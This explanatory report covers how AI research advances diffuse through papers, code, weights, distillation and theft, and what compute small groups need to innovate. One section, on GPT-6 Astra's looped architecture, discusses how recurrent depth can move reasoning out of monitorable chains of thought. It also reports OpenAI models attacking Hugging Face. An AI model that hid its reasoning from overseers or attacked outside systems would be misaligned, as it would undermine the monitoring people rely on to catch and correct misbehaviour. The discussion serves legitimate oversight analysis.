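# How AI breakthroughs reach individual researchers and small groups, and why publication is hard to control

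## What spreads when an AI breakthrough is published?

Almost every prominent artificial intelligence (AI) system of the 2020s is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A computer sets the weights through *training*, in which the program makes predictions about many examples and a fixed procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Much of AI research is a search for better training methods. By long custom, researchers publish their findings. They usually do so in a *preprint*, a paper posted on a public website before peer review, which anyone can read and try to use that day.

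The custom of publishing research openly comes from academic science, and it fits AI awkwardly. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Toby Shevlane observes that AI researchers build the things they study, and that other people can use those things. Readers may therefore receive the system itself as well as a description of it. Those readers include *non-state actors*, meaning people or groups who act outside any government, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or someone alone at home. How much they can do depends on what they have received, which is often much less than a working system.

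### What goes into a model

Building and running a model involves six things. The *method* is the idea, such as a new way of wiring the network or a new rule for adjusting the weights. *Code* puts the method into a form that a computer can execute. *Data* are the examples. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run the system. Training compute is measured in *FLOP*, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, classed a language model with OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 only if its training had taken at least 10²³ FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros. The *weights* are the result of training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. People also need *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that they learn by doing and never fully write down.

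*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how to reproduce papers automatically, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a reader cannot settle from the paper alone but could settle with fuller resources. The code of related papers reveals some of these decisions, because authors reuse components without saying so. Others become clear only when somebody runs the program and watches the training logs. The rest are habits of the whole community, such as the standard way to clean a dataset, which no single paper spells out. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it leaves out any skill that nobody could reconstruct. It implies that a reader with hardware and patience can recover part of what the authors left unsaid.

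AI systems differ in how much they depend on compute and how much on algorithms. An OpenAI interviewee whom Shevlane calls Robin said GPT-3 was mostly about compute, since its design closely followed GPT-2's. By contrast, Robin said that more of the advantage of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, lay in its algorithm. Learning only the method would therefore have helped a competitor more with AlphaFold than with GPT-3.

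Shevlane's interviews, from 2019 to 2021, also show what researchers of that period expected each other to share. A conference paper ran to about eight pages, its authors could come from anywhere, and once it was out nobody owned the ideas in it: authors could demand a citation but could not forbid a use. Alongside the paper, researchers put their code on a site such as GitHub. Where retraining the model would cost others weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues expected the weights as well. They expected new datasets too, though Google and Facebook kept some of theirs in-house. The usual kinds of release differ like this:

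| Ingredient | Paper | Code repository | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Described, with gaps | In working form | Structure of the model only |
| Code | No | Yes, sometimes incomplete | Enough to run the model |
| Data | A description | Sometimes tools to collect them | No |
| Compute | No | No | Training already paid for; running it is not |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | Little | Some | Little needed to run the model, more to alter it |

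An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day.

Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much the smaller pieces would help a group building its own GPT-3. Knowing all the *hyperparameters* (the settings a developer chooses before training) would save about 8% of the compute cost, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, by perhaps two months, but Meta by only two weeks, presumably because Meta had more people who could write it. These are one researcher's guesses from a handful of cases, but none of the pieces seems decisive on its own.

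The news that GPT-3 worked may have mattered more. In Cottier's view, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not grasped how useful it would be or how predictably performance would improve with size. They learned both from the paper, even though OpenAI withheld the code and weights.

### How an advance travels

*Diffusion* is the process by which others acquire a method, program or trained model that one actor has made. Cottier calls what spreads an *artefact*, and treats *replication* as only one way of getting it. To replicate a model in his sense, a developer must start from random weights, use the same architecture, and come within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests. Far more people may have a model than could make one. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly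 known model of its class came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with academics or a state body. Yet by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model on their own set-up, because Meta had given researchers its replica, OPT-175B, and the BigScience collaboration had released a similar model, BLOOM, to everyone.

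The most familiar way for a breakthrough to spread is through a published paper, with or without code. Groups that work from a paper rarely copy it exactly. Before OPT-175B appeared in May 2022, the other groups that Cottier found with models of its class had all changed the recipe in some way, and none had made its weights widely available. A reader of the paper still lacks compute and, after that, people who have trained a large model before.

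Researchers may also discover the same idea independently, in which case secrecy does little more than delay its spread. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the work behind it secret, another group would have matched it in about six months, with an interval of one to eighteen months. A group that rediscovers a method has no evidence from anyone else that it is worth a large training run.

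People who receive a model's weights don't have to train the model themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, contrasts weights with military drones, which need a factory and a supply line. Weights can be copied without taking them from anyone else, can cross borders immediately and are hard to recall. According to the paper, using them effectively still takes compute, data, people and a workflow that the model can fit into. Recipients also lack the training data, so they cannot easily rebuild the model or find out why it behaves as it does.

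*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer who can query a closed model collects its answers and uses them as training examples, which transfers some of the model's ability without access to its weights. The developer still needs a model to train and chips to train it on. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter report from July 2026, says that no outsider knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came from distilling American ones. It also reports leaked remarks in which the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000.

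Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that is not in any paper. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop people from taking their general expertise to a new job. The new employer gains their judgement about what to try and what to avoid, but not the old employer's code, data or machines, unless someone takes them illegally.

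The remaining routes are theft and leaks. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the introduction to Cottier's series, names both as possible routes, but Cottier left them out of his case studies because they had played no visible part by 2022. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, and many derivative models followed. Someone who steals weights can do much the same with them as someone who downloads them, but lacks the documentation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that run only on particular hardware as a possible remedy, since a stolen copy would be of little use without the matching machine.

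Ordinary use of a chatbot doesn't spread a breakthrough by any of these routes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between AI software as information, which people can copy and share, and as a tool, which they can use remotely while the developer keeps the weights. Someone who sends questions to GPT-3 over the internet gets no copy of the model, and OpenAI can cut off their access. Compromises between the two tend to fail. Microsoft once released most of a chatbot, DialoGPT, but left out the code for generating replies because the replies could be offensive. The release was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute had the complete chatbot.

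### From a posted paper to a working system

Suppose a doctoral student invents a new rule for updating a model's weights that lets a small language model reach a given performance with half the usual compute. Improvements that lower the compute needed for a given capability are called *algorithmic progress*. She posts an eight-page paper with a link to her code. At this stage, a reader needs no money, only enough background to follow the mathematics.

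The reader then tries the method. A small test takes one or two graphics processors and some days of work, much of it spent on decisions the paper left out. In 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to rebuild GPT-2. Shevlane reports that Leahy had never used this type of model and thought the code OpenAI had released gave him roughly 80% of what he needed. The rest took him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google lent him for free. His model was clearly worse than the original. Another researcher thought he had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some training settings. Leahy fell short because he lacked tacit knowledge, even though he had the method, the code and the computing power.

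The student's rule has so far worked on a small model. Only a large run can show whether the gain holds on a model a thousand times larger, and a large run needs engineering that a small one doesn't. GPT-2 could generally fit on a single processor, but engineers had to split GPT-3 across many machines and keep them all in step. Leahy, by then a leading member of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that he could not have done that alone and that it took five to ten good engineers. Even with them, his group stalled because the chips its sponsor had ordered did not arrive.

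Rethink Priorities estimated what this stage cost for GPT-3 (2020) and for Meta's replica of it (2022). The raw text for GPT-3 would have cost around $660,000 to assemble. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3, with a core team of 25, and $1.7 million for the replica, with a team of 11. Failed attempts and preliminary experiments raised these sums to $49 million and $6 million, roughly three to four times the cost of the final run alone. Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier judged that only the best three to seven laboratories could have managed a replica with $2 million for compute, but that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have done it with $10 million, since they could afford more failed attempts. All these estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, and the models are long out of date.

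Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it. In 2022, running BLOOM on rented machines for a day cost about $240 and produced 150 million words. Setting it up required one very good computer science graduate and three months. The same output through OpenAI's paid interface cost $4,000 and required almost no skill. A propaganda operation that produced as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would have needed about $160,000 of compute and ten specialists. Hardware requirements have fallen since then. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how developers now transfer abilities from large systems into compact models that run on consumer devices.

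The other threshold is skill, which also depends on what the reader starts from. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts potential misusers into five tiers of technical ability: people who type prompts into an existing service, people who run a model themselves, people who build larger workflows around models, people who change the weights, and people who achieve what the field had thought impossible. Training a model with the student's rule requires fourth-tier skill. But if a company uses the rule to train a large model and releases the weights, someone in the second tier can benefit from her idea without reading her paper.

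### Two claims

The story of the student contains two disputable claims. One is that a single scientist's paper can advance the state of the art. This could mean only that a scientist with few resources finds a method that the richest developers then adopt. It could also mean that she builds a system that matches theirs, but the GPT-3 figures were already strong evidence against that in 2022.

The other claim is that nobody can reliably stop the advance once it is public. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* comes close to this, saying that prevention becomes very hard once powerful weights or critical algorithmic insights reach the public or malicious actors. Leahy went further and told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment the paper came out. At the time, his own group had read the paper closely and was waiting for a delivery of chips.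 The claim may well hold for ideas but not, for at least some years, for the systems they make possible.

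## Can one researcher or a small group still advance the state of the art?

In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained an image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games. Their network, AlexNet, won the field's main contest by a wide margin. The three researchers had found a better way to build a network, taken the lead on a *benchmark* (a standard set of test problems on which developers compare their systems), and trained what people would now call a frontier model. Small groups today still invent components that the largest developers adopt, and one occasionally leads a benchmark, but they can no longer train a frontier model.

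### Components that larger developers adopted

A *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all language models, compares each word of a text with the others, but the comparison alone ignores word order. It would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so developers have to add information about position. In 2021 Jianlin Su and five colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a software company in Shenzhen, proposed a way to do this called *rotary position embeddings*. A transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers. Su's method takes the numbers in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the word's position, which is mθ for the word at position m. When the model compares the words at positions m and n, the rotations partly cancel, and position affects the result only through the difference, (m − n)θ. The fifth and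 eighth words of a text therefore have the same relative position as the 105th and 108th. The method adds no weights and takes a few lines of code.

Su first described the idea on his Chinese-language blog. The paper reported a small gain on a standard test of English-to-German translation, where the new model scored 27.5 and an ordinary transformer scored 27.3. The volunteers of EleutherAI tried the method within weeks, found that it worked well across many kinds of model, and built it into their own GPT-J. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA later used it too. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists it among the 26 company-affiliated innovations that the largest documented language models had adopted.

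Keller Jordan published *Muon* in a 2024 blog post. Muon is an *optimiser*, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The usual optimiser, Adam, comes from a 2014 paper by two people and scales the adjustment to each weight separately, while Muon works on the whole grid of weights in a layer. An ordinary update to that grid tends to push hard in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The update M can be factored into USVᵀ, where S holds the strength of the push in each direction. Muon drops S and applies UVᵀ, so that every direction gets an equal push. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Jordan approximated it with a few matrix multiplications. Muon cut the record time by about a quarter in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight processors.

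A contest of that size could not show whether Muon would help a large model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this in 2025. Its engineers had to add a term that stops the weights from growing too large and rescale the updates for grids of different shapes. Moonshot reported that, with these changes, Muon matched Adam's results using roughly half the training compute. The company made this measurement itself, and such comparisons depend on how carefully the experimenter has tuned the older rule. Still, Moonshot later used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, which suggests it had confidence in the method.

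### Recurrent depth

A transformer passes each *token*, a word or part of a word, through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A *looped* transformer, or one with *recurrent depth*, sends the result back through some or all of the same layers before it produces any output. A simple example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, which the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes in an article that Wallstreetcn published in Chinese translation as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The model runs all 22 of its layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation with 22 layers' worth of weights.

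This saves memory for weights but little else. The machine still works through 44 layers, which takes about as much computation as 44 separate ones, and it has to store its intermediate results for each pass. Looping therefore uses less computing power per prompt, as some press accounts say it does, only if the model also needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents evidence that this can happen, since a research model's written reasoning grew shorter as the company added loops. The extra passes also improved the model's handling of long texts, but not its recall of facts, which depends mostly on how many weights a model has.

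Recurrent depth dates from 2018, when five researchers, most of them at Google, published *Universal Transformers*. In 2025 Jonas Geiping's group, drawn from a German institute, the University of Maryland and a US national laboratory, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Huginn can repeat its middle layers as often as the user likes and spend more passes on some tokens than on others. Recurrent depth is a poor example of an outsider's invention, because it came mostly from Google researchers, and testing it at even moderate scale took Frontier, a huge US government supercomputer.

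Two lone authors have since worked on the details, and neither needed anyone's permission or a supercomputer. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, changed how a looped model learns to cope with different numbers of passes and how each pass takes in the original text. The first change beat Huginn's rule, and the second beat existing alternatives, at every size Ma tried, from 100 million to 1.6 billion weights. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found five bugs that stopped the released Nanbeige model from running on Apple computers. His repairs raised its success rate on part of a test of practical tasks from zero to as much as 30%.

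Two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported, citing insiders, that the model used recurrent depth and that this could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible, which in effect concedes that Astra loops to some extent. Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in the online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* Depth here means the number of sequential steps the model must perform before it writes a token. If he is right, Astra can do no more unwritten reasoning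 in one stretch than an ordinary transformer with up to twice GPT-4's layers. He promised to give details of the architecture later, but did not say which layers repeat or how many times.

Neither Pachocki's statement nor Kahn's report traces the design to a paper. A link to academic work is plausible because Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Universal Transformers*, later moved to OpenAI. But anyone who wants a deeper network without more weights might think of running the layers twice, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI drew on Kaiser's paper, Huginn or any other academic work. The origin of the open model's design is clearer. Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) cites an earlier looped-transformer paper as the source of its architecture. The lab belongs to Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company.

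Since Astra, other developers have taken up looping, including in open-weight models. ITHome's *商汤开源 SenseNova Loop-9B-Preview，宣称媲美 27B 参数大小模型* describes the preview that the Chinese company SenseTime released on 30 October, and TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) covers the release of the weights and code in November. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, gives the layer plan of Inkling 2 Mini. Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) gives the number of looped layers in GLM-5.4, the flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's promise to open the weights once it has finished making the model safer.

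| Model | Date (2026) | What repeats | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July | All 22 layers, twice | Open |
| SenseNova Loop-9B | October to November | The middle layers; the first four and last four run once | Open |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | The middle 12 of 24 layers, three times | Open |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 28 layers, twice | Promised |

It is easier to establish that labs use looping than that it helps. SenseTime claims that its model, with 9 billion weights, matches models with 27 billion. Z.ai claims that its model, with 750 billion, matches models with two or three trillion, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model itself. Nanbeige's base model scored 53.3 on a test of graduate-level science, against 36.2 for its predecessor, but the lab had also improved the training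 data, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from looping. A more informative comparison comes from Z.ai, where, Sina reports, the looped version of a model with 30 billion weights did markedly better at mathematics and science for about 10% more training compute. However, the article is openly promotional, and Z.ai ran the comparison itself.

**The dispute over Astra.** Current models write out intermediate steps, their *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Looping moves some of this reasoning into numbers that nobody can read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn a practical reason for concern. After several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face,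 a company that hosts AI models, in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that OpenAI's example would make the technique normal and lead competitors to take it further. But the method had been public for eight years, since *Universal Transformers* appeared in 2018, and anyone could have downloaded a working looped model in July, before the news about Astra broke. OpenAI's decision not to publish a recipe therefore made little difference. The leak did show competitors that the leading developer thought looping worth using, much as Google had learned from GPT-3 that size was worth paying for. It is hard to say whether this influenced SenseTime, Thinking Machines or Z.ai. Their releases came two to three months later, which is not long for developing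 and training a model, and others were already working on looping before the leak.

Raschka disputes the danger as well. In the article that Wallstreetcn translated, he argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than the stronger Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this to mean that Sol was harder to monitor. OpenAI concedes in its documentation that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping caused it.

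The best measurements so far come from Thinking Machines Lab, which released its models and built a research version of Inkling with an adjustable number of passes. The length of task the model could do without writing anything down, measured in human working time, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of sequential reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with. Looping therefore increases the reasoning a model can do without writing it down, as critics said. But the written reasoning stayed legible, and the model showed no upward trend in tests for sabotage. These results cover one small model, measured by its maker, but outsiders can download the research version and repeat the tests, which they can't do with Astra.

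### Leading a benchmark

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model in 2025. The network has two layers and about 7 million weights, making it roughly five hundred times smaller than Huginn. It is another looped design, which keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. On each round, it revises the notes several times and then uses them to revise the draft. She tested it on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are puzzles where a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. She reported that it solved about 45% of the first set and 8% of the harder second set, ahead of several large language models of the time.

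Large models have since far surpassed those scores on the same puzzle sets. Attention has moved to a third set, ARC-AGI-3, for which *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) cites scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The small model had trained on puzzles like those in the tests and could do little else; it could not answer a question in English. But her demonstration that a tiny network could do so well by revising its own answer is still a contribution to method, regardless of how the model ranks.

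Johan Land took the lead on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026 without training a model. He wrote a program that put the puzzles to commercial frontier models in several ways and combined their answers. He depended on models that companies had spent vast sums to develop, and one of those companies, Google, soon passed him with Gemini 3 Deep Think. An individual can compete in this way because the software around a model can greatly affect its score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the same Astra weights scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

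Small companies also make benchmark claims that their full results don't support. FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, published a paper on looped world models in June 2026, about three months before the reports on Astra. In October it announced that a looped video model with 94 million weights had beaten one with 5 billion. According to Sina, the small model won on 7 of 16 measures and lost on 8, and the remaining measure could not separate them. FaceMind ran the evaluation itself, on very small images. The result is still remarkable for a model 53 times smaller, but it doesn't show that the small model was better overall. In November a longer FaceMind report became public and then disappeared without a full explanation. By then the press had enough information to describe what it covered.

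### The ideas that did not spread

All these cases are successes, and somebody who looks only at successes will think them common. Failures mostly leave no trace, because researchers seldom write them up. One exception is Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, wanted to know whether a finished model would improve if it simply ran some of its layers again, with no retraining. An earlier paper had reported that this worked. The rule was

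x ← x + (1/K)(g(x) − x),

where x is the model's internal state, g is a group of neighbouring layers and K is the number of repeats. Each repeat moves the state only a fraction 1/K of the way towards what the layers would produce, because plain repetition tends to throw off the layers that come after. The earlier paper had found a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test for a model with 4 billion weights, but at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion.

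Digisensus tried dozens of settings on a model with 27 billion weights and 34 on one with 125 billion. None improved accuracy by more than chance would explain, and some made the smaller model worse. Boss Zhipin's lab similarly found that training a looped model from scratch worked much better than converting a finished one. SenseTime did start from an existing model, so conversion may work with enough further training. A reader with a downloaded model but no budget for training still seems to get little from the idea.

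Cottier and colleagues partly correct for survivorship, since they began with what the large models contained and worked back to the inventors. They took the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 and checked which of 26 innovations each had used. Google, not counting DeepMind, had originated 14 of the innovations, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models had adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. By this count, a few large companies produced most of the innovations that mattered, and the rotary method from Shenzhen was a rare exception.

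However, the count covers only innovations with at least one company behind them. It leaves out purely academic work, including the Adam optimiser, so it cannot give universities' share of innovations. Its authors urge particular caution because their choice of innovations and their judgements about who came first are somewhat arbitrary. The data are also from 2023, before Muon existed and before any flagship model used looping.

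The same study's references list Noam Shazeer, then at Google, as an author of the papers behind nine of the 26 innovations. He is the only author on two of them, multi-query attention and the SwiGLU activation. Several other innovations come from papers with two or three authors. A single researcher could still change how everyone builds language models, but had the best chance at a company that could try the idea on a large model the following week. Su lacked that advantage and had to wait for volunteers to notice his method.

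Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60% the year before, while universities remained the leading source of highly cited papers. According to research that Cottier and colleagues cite, papers with a company among their authors receive about twice as many citations each as those without. Universities seem to lead in highly cited papers because they write many good ones, but they seem to have almost no role left in building prominent models.

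Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than any of this. Jordan's contest used eight processors, while Raschka mentions that Nvidia's chief executive has put the number used to train Astra at about 100,000. New organisations can still reach the frontier. Anthropic started in 2021, and by 2023 Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Claude 2 had taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have made it the third-largest training run known. But Anthropic had hired many people from OpenAI, and it was no longer a small group by the time it trained Claude 2.

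## How much computing power and labour does a new method need?

Inventing a method costs far less than training a frontier model with it, but it still takes computing power and labour. The inventor has to train models with and without the method to find out whether it helps, and somebody has to write the code, watch the runs and interpret the results. The computing power used in these experiments has grown quickly since the transformer appeared in 2017. The labour has recently become much cheaper because AI agents can do part of it.

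### The compute behind 36 innovations

The main attempt to measure the compute is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models of 2024, whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 innovations in *pretraining* from these models and their direct predecessors. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including variants built only for comparison.

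Barnett distinguished total FLOP from *hardware capacity*, the number of FLOP per second that the researchers' machines could perform, because some innovations need a lot of one and little of the other. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible total compute. Most of these nine are ways of dividing the training of a large model among many chips. They leave the model's mathematics unchanged, so their inventors could check them with a few training steps instead of a full run, but still needed the chips. ZeRO, which divides the contents of memory among processors so that none has to hold a full copy, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip used as a common unit. Another method took the equivalent of nearly 500. A student could have thought of either method but would not have had the hardware to test it.

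Other innovations were cheap in both respects. Barnett estimates that all the models in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on paper and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, which gives

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours on one chip. The assumed speed is realistic. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a free program for training small language models, and its documentation on Mintlify happens to give the same figure of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model about as capable as GPT-2. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, trained one in just over three hours on eight H100s for about $73. That works out at $3 per chip-hour, so anyone could now rerun the transformer experiments for less than $100. The original authors had to find out which experiments were worth running, and no chip has made that part cheaper.

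The same division gives the following times for other innovations on Barnett's list:

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into common fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| SwiGLU activation | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 16 days |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 days |
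| FlashAttention, a faster way to compare words | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how to divide compute between model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| DeepSeek's multi-token prediction | 2024 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 14 years |

Nobody would use one chip for the last two, of course. A thousand H100s would finish DeepSeek's experiments in five days.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed with limited compute. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s, would have ruled out about half of them. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett was studying regulation, but small groups already work under roughly similar limits, so the result also indicates what they could have invented.

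For that purpose, "about half" is too high. Barnett applied the two limits separately, but a group with eight chips and a modest budget faces both at once. By a count of his entries, only 11 to 14 of the 36 innovations clearly or arguably fit under both. The hardware result is also based on incomplete data, because he could estimate hardware for only 23 of the innovations. Twelve of the 36 took more than 10²² FLOP, and ten of those twelve have no hardware figure. Most of those ten would probably have failed the hardware test, since an experiment of 10²³ FLOP would take eight H100s a year.

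The date of an innovation matters even more. All eight innovations from 2024 took at least 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-2. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, Barnett found that the total FLOP behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Over the same period, a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so researchers were also spending more money. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, the work would take a month and cost about $2 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a doctoral student could not.

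But the trend shows how much computing power researchers used, and they may have needed much less. People with a thousand chips have little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that if chips were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and abandon hopeless ones sooner. Muon, which is missing from his list because neither model used it, appeared in 2024 and was first shown to work on eight processors.

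Other gaps in the data make innovation appear to need less compute than it does. Barnett's totals leave out most failed experiments, because papers seldom report them. The totals also leave out later tests by other people of whether a method still helps on a large model. For rotary embeddings, he counts the experiments in the paper from Shenzhen but not the tests with which EleutherAI persuaded others. He could study only open models, so his data exclude the methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. Those companies have the most chips, so their methods may well have taken the most compute.

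### What a university researcher has

Barnett's figures are easier to interpret alongside academics' budgets. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one project. Typically, they could use four processors for a few days, while the better-off could keep four for weeks. Only 10% had access to any H100s, and 85% had no money to rent computers. For 41%, the university's machines could not work together on a single job, which rules out any model too big for one machine. The survey recruited people by word of mouth and social media in April 2024, so the numbers are rough and now old.

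A researcher who runs four A100s, the generation before the H100, for a week at 40% of their rated speed gets about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough for the transformer or rotary embeddings but not for SwiGLU. Of the innovations on Barnett's list that required serious training, none from 2022 or later would fit within that amount of compute.

Careful engineering can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 processors in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated from short timing tests that four A100 processors could train it in 18 days with the best combination of memory-saving techniques, using less than half as many processor-days. A version with seven billion weights would still take 170 days on the same four processors.

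Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations came from universities. Five of those, including FlashAttention and the version of the Adam optimiser that most developers now use, needed no more hardware than three H100s. One of the others used the equivalent of 400 H100s. So academics can contribute to the largest models, mostly by working on problems that fit on a small machine.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

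Innovations differ in importance, which a simple count ignores. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the importance of each one by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs C FLOP of training to reach a certain performance, and a new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to reach the same performance, then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the compute. Some methods have the same gain at every scale, while those whose gain changes with C are called *scale-dependent*.

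The group, most of whom work at MIT, wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, a procedure called *ablation*. The components included the activation function, the way of marking word positions and the optimiser. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all the tested improvements together raised it by less than a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The multiplied gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an *LSTM*, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, but the actual figure at that scale was 7.9.

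The researchers then compared the LSTM and the transformer at a range of sizes, up to just under 30 million weights. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and subtracted the part that no model could eliminate. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reaching a lower loss takes more compute with either network, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

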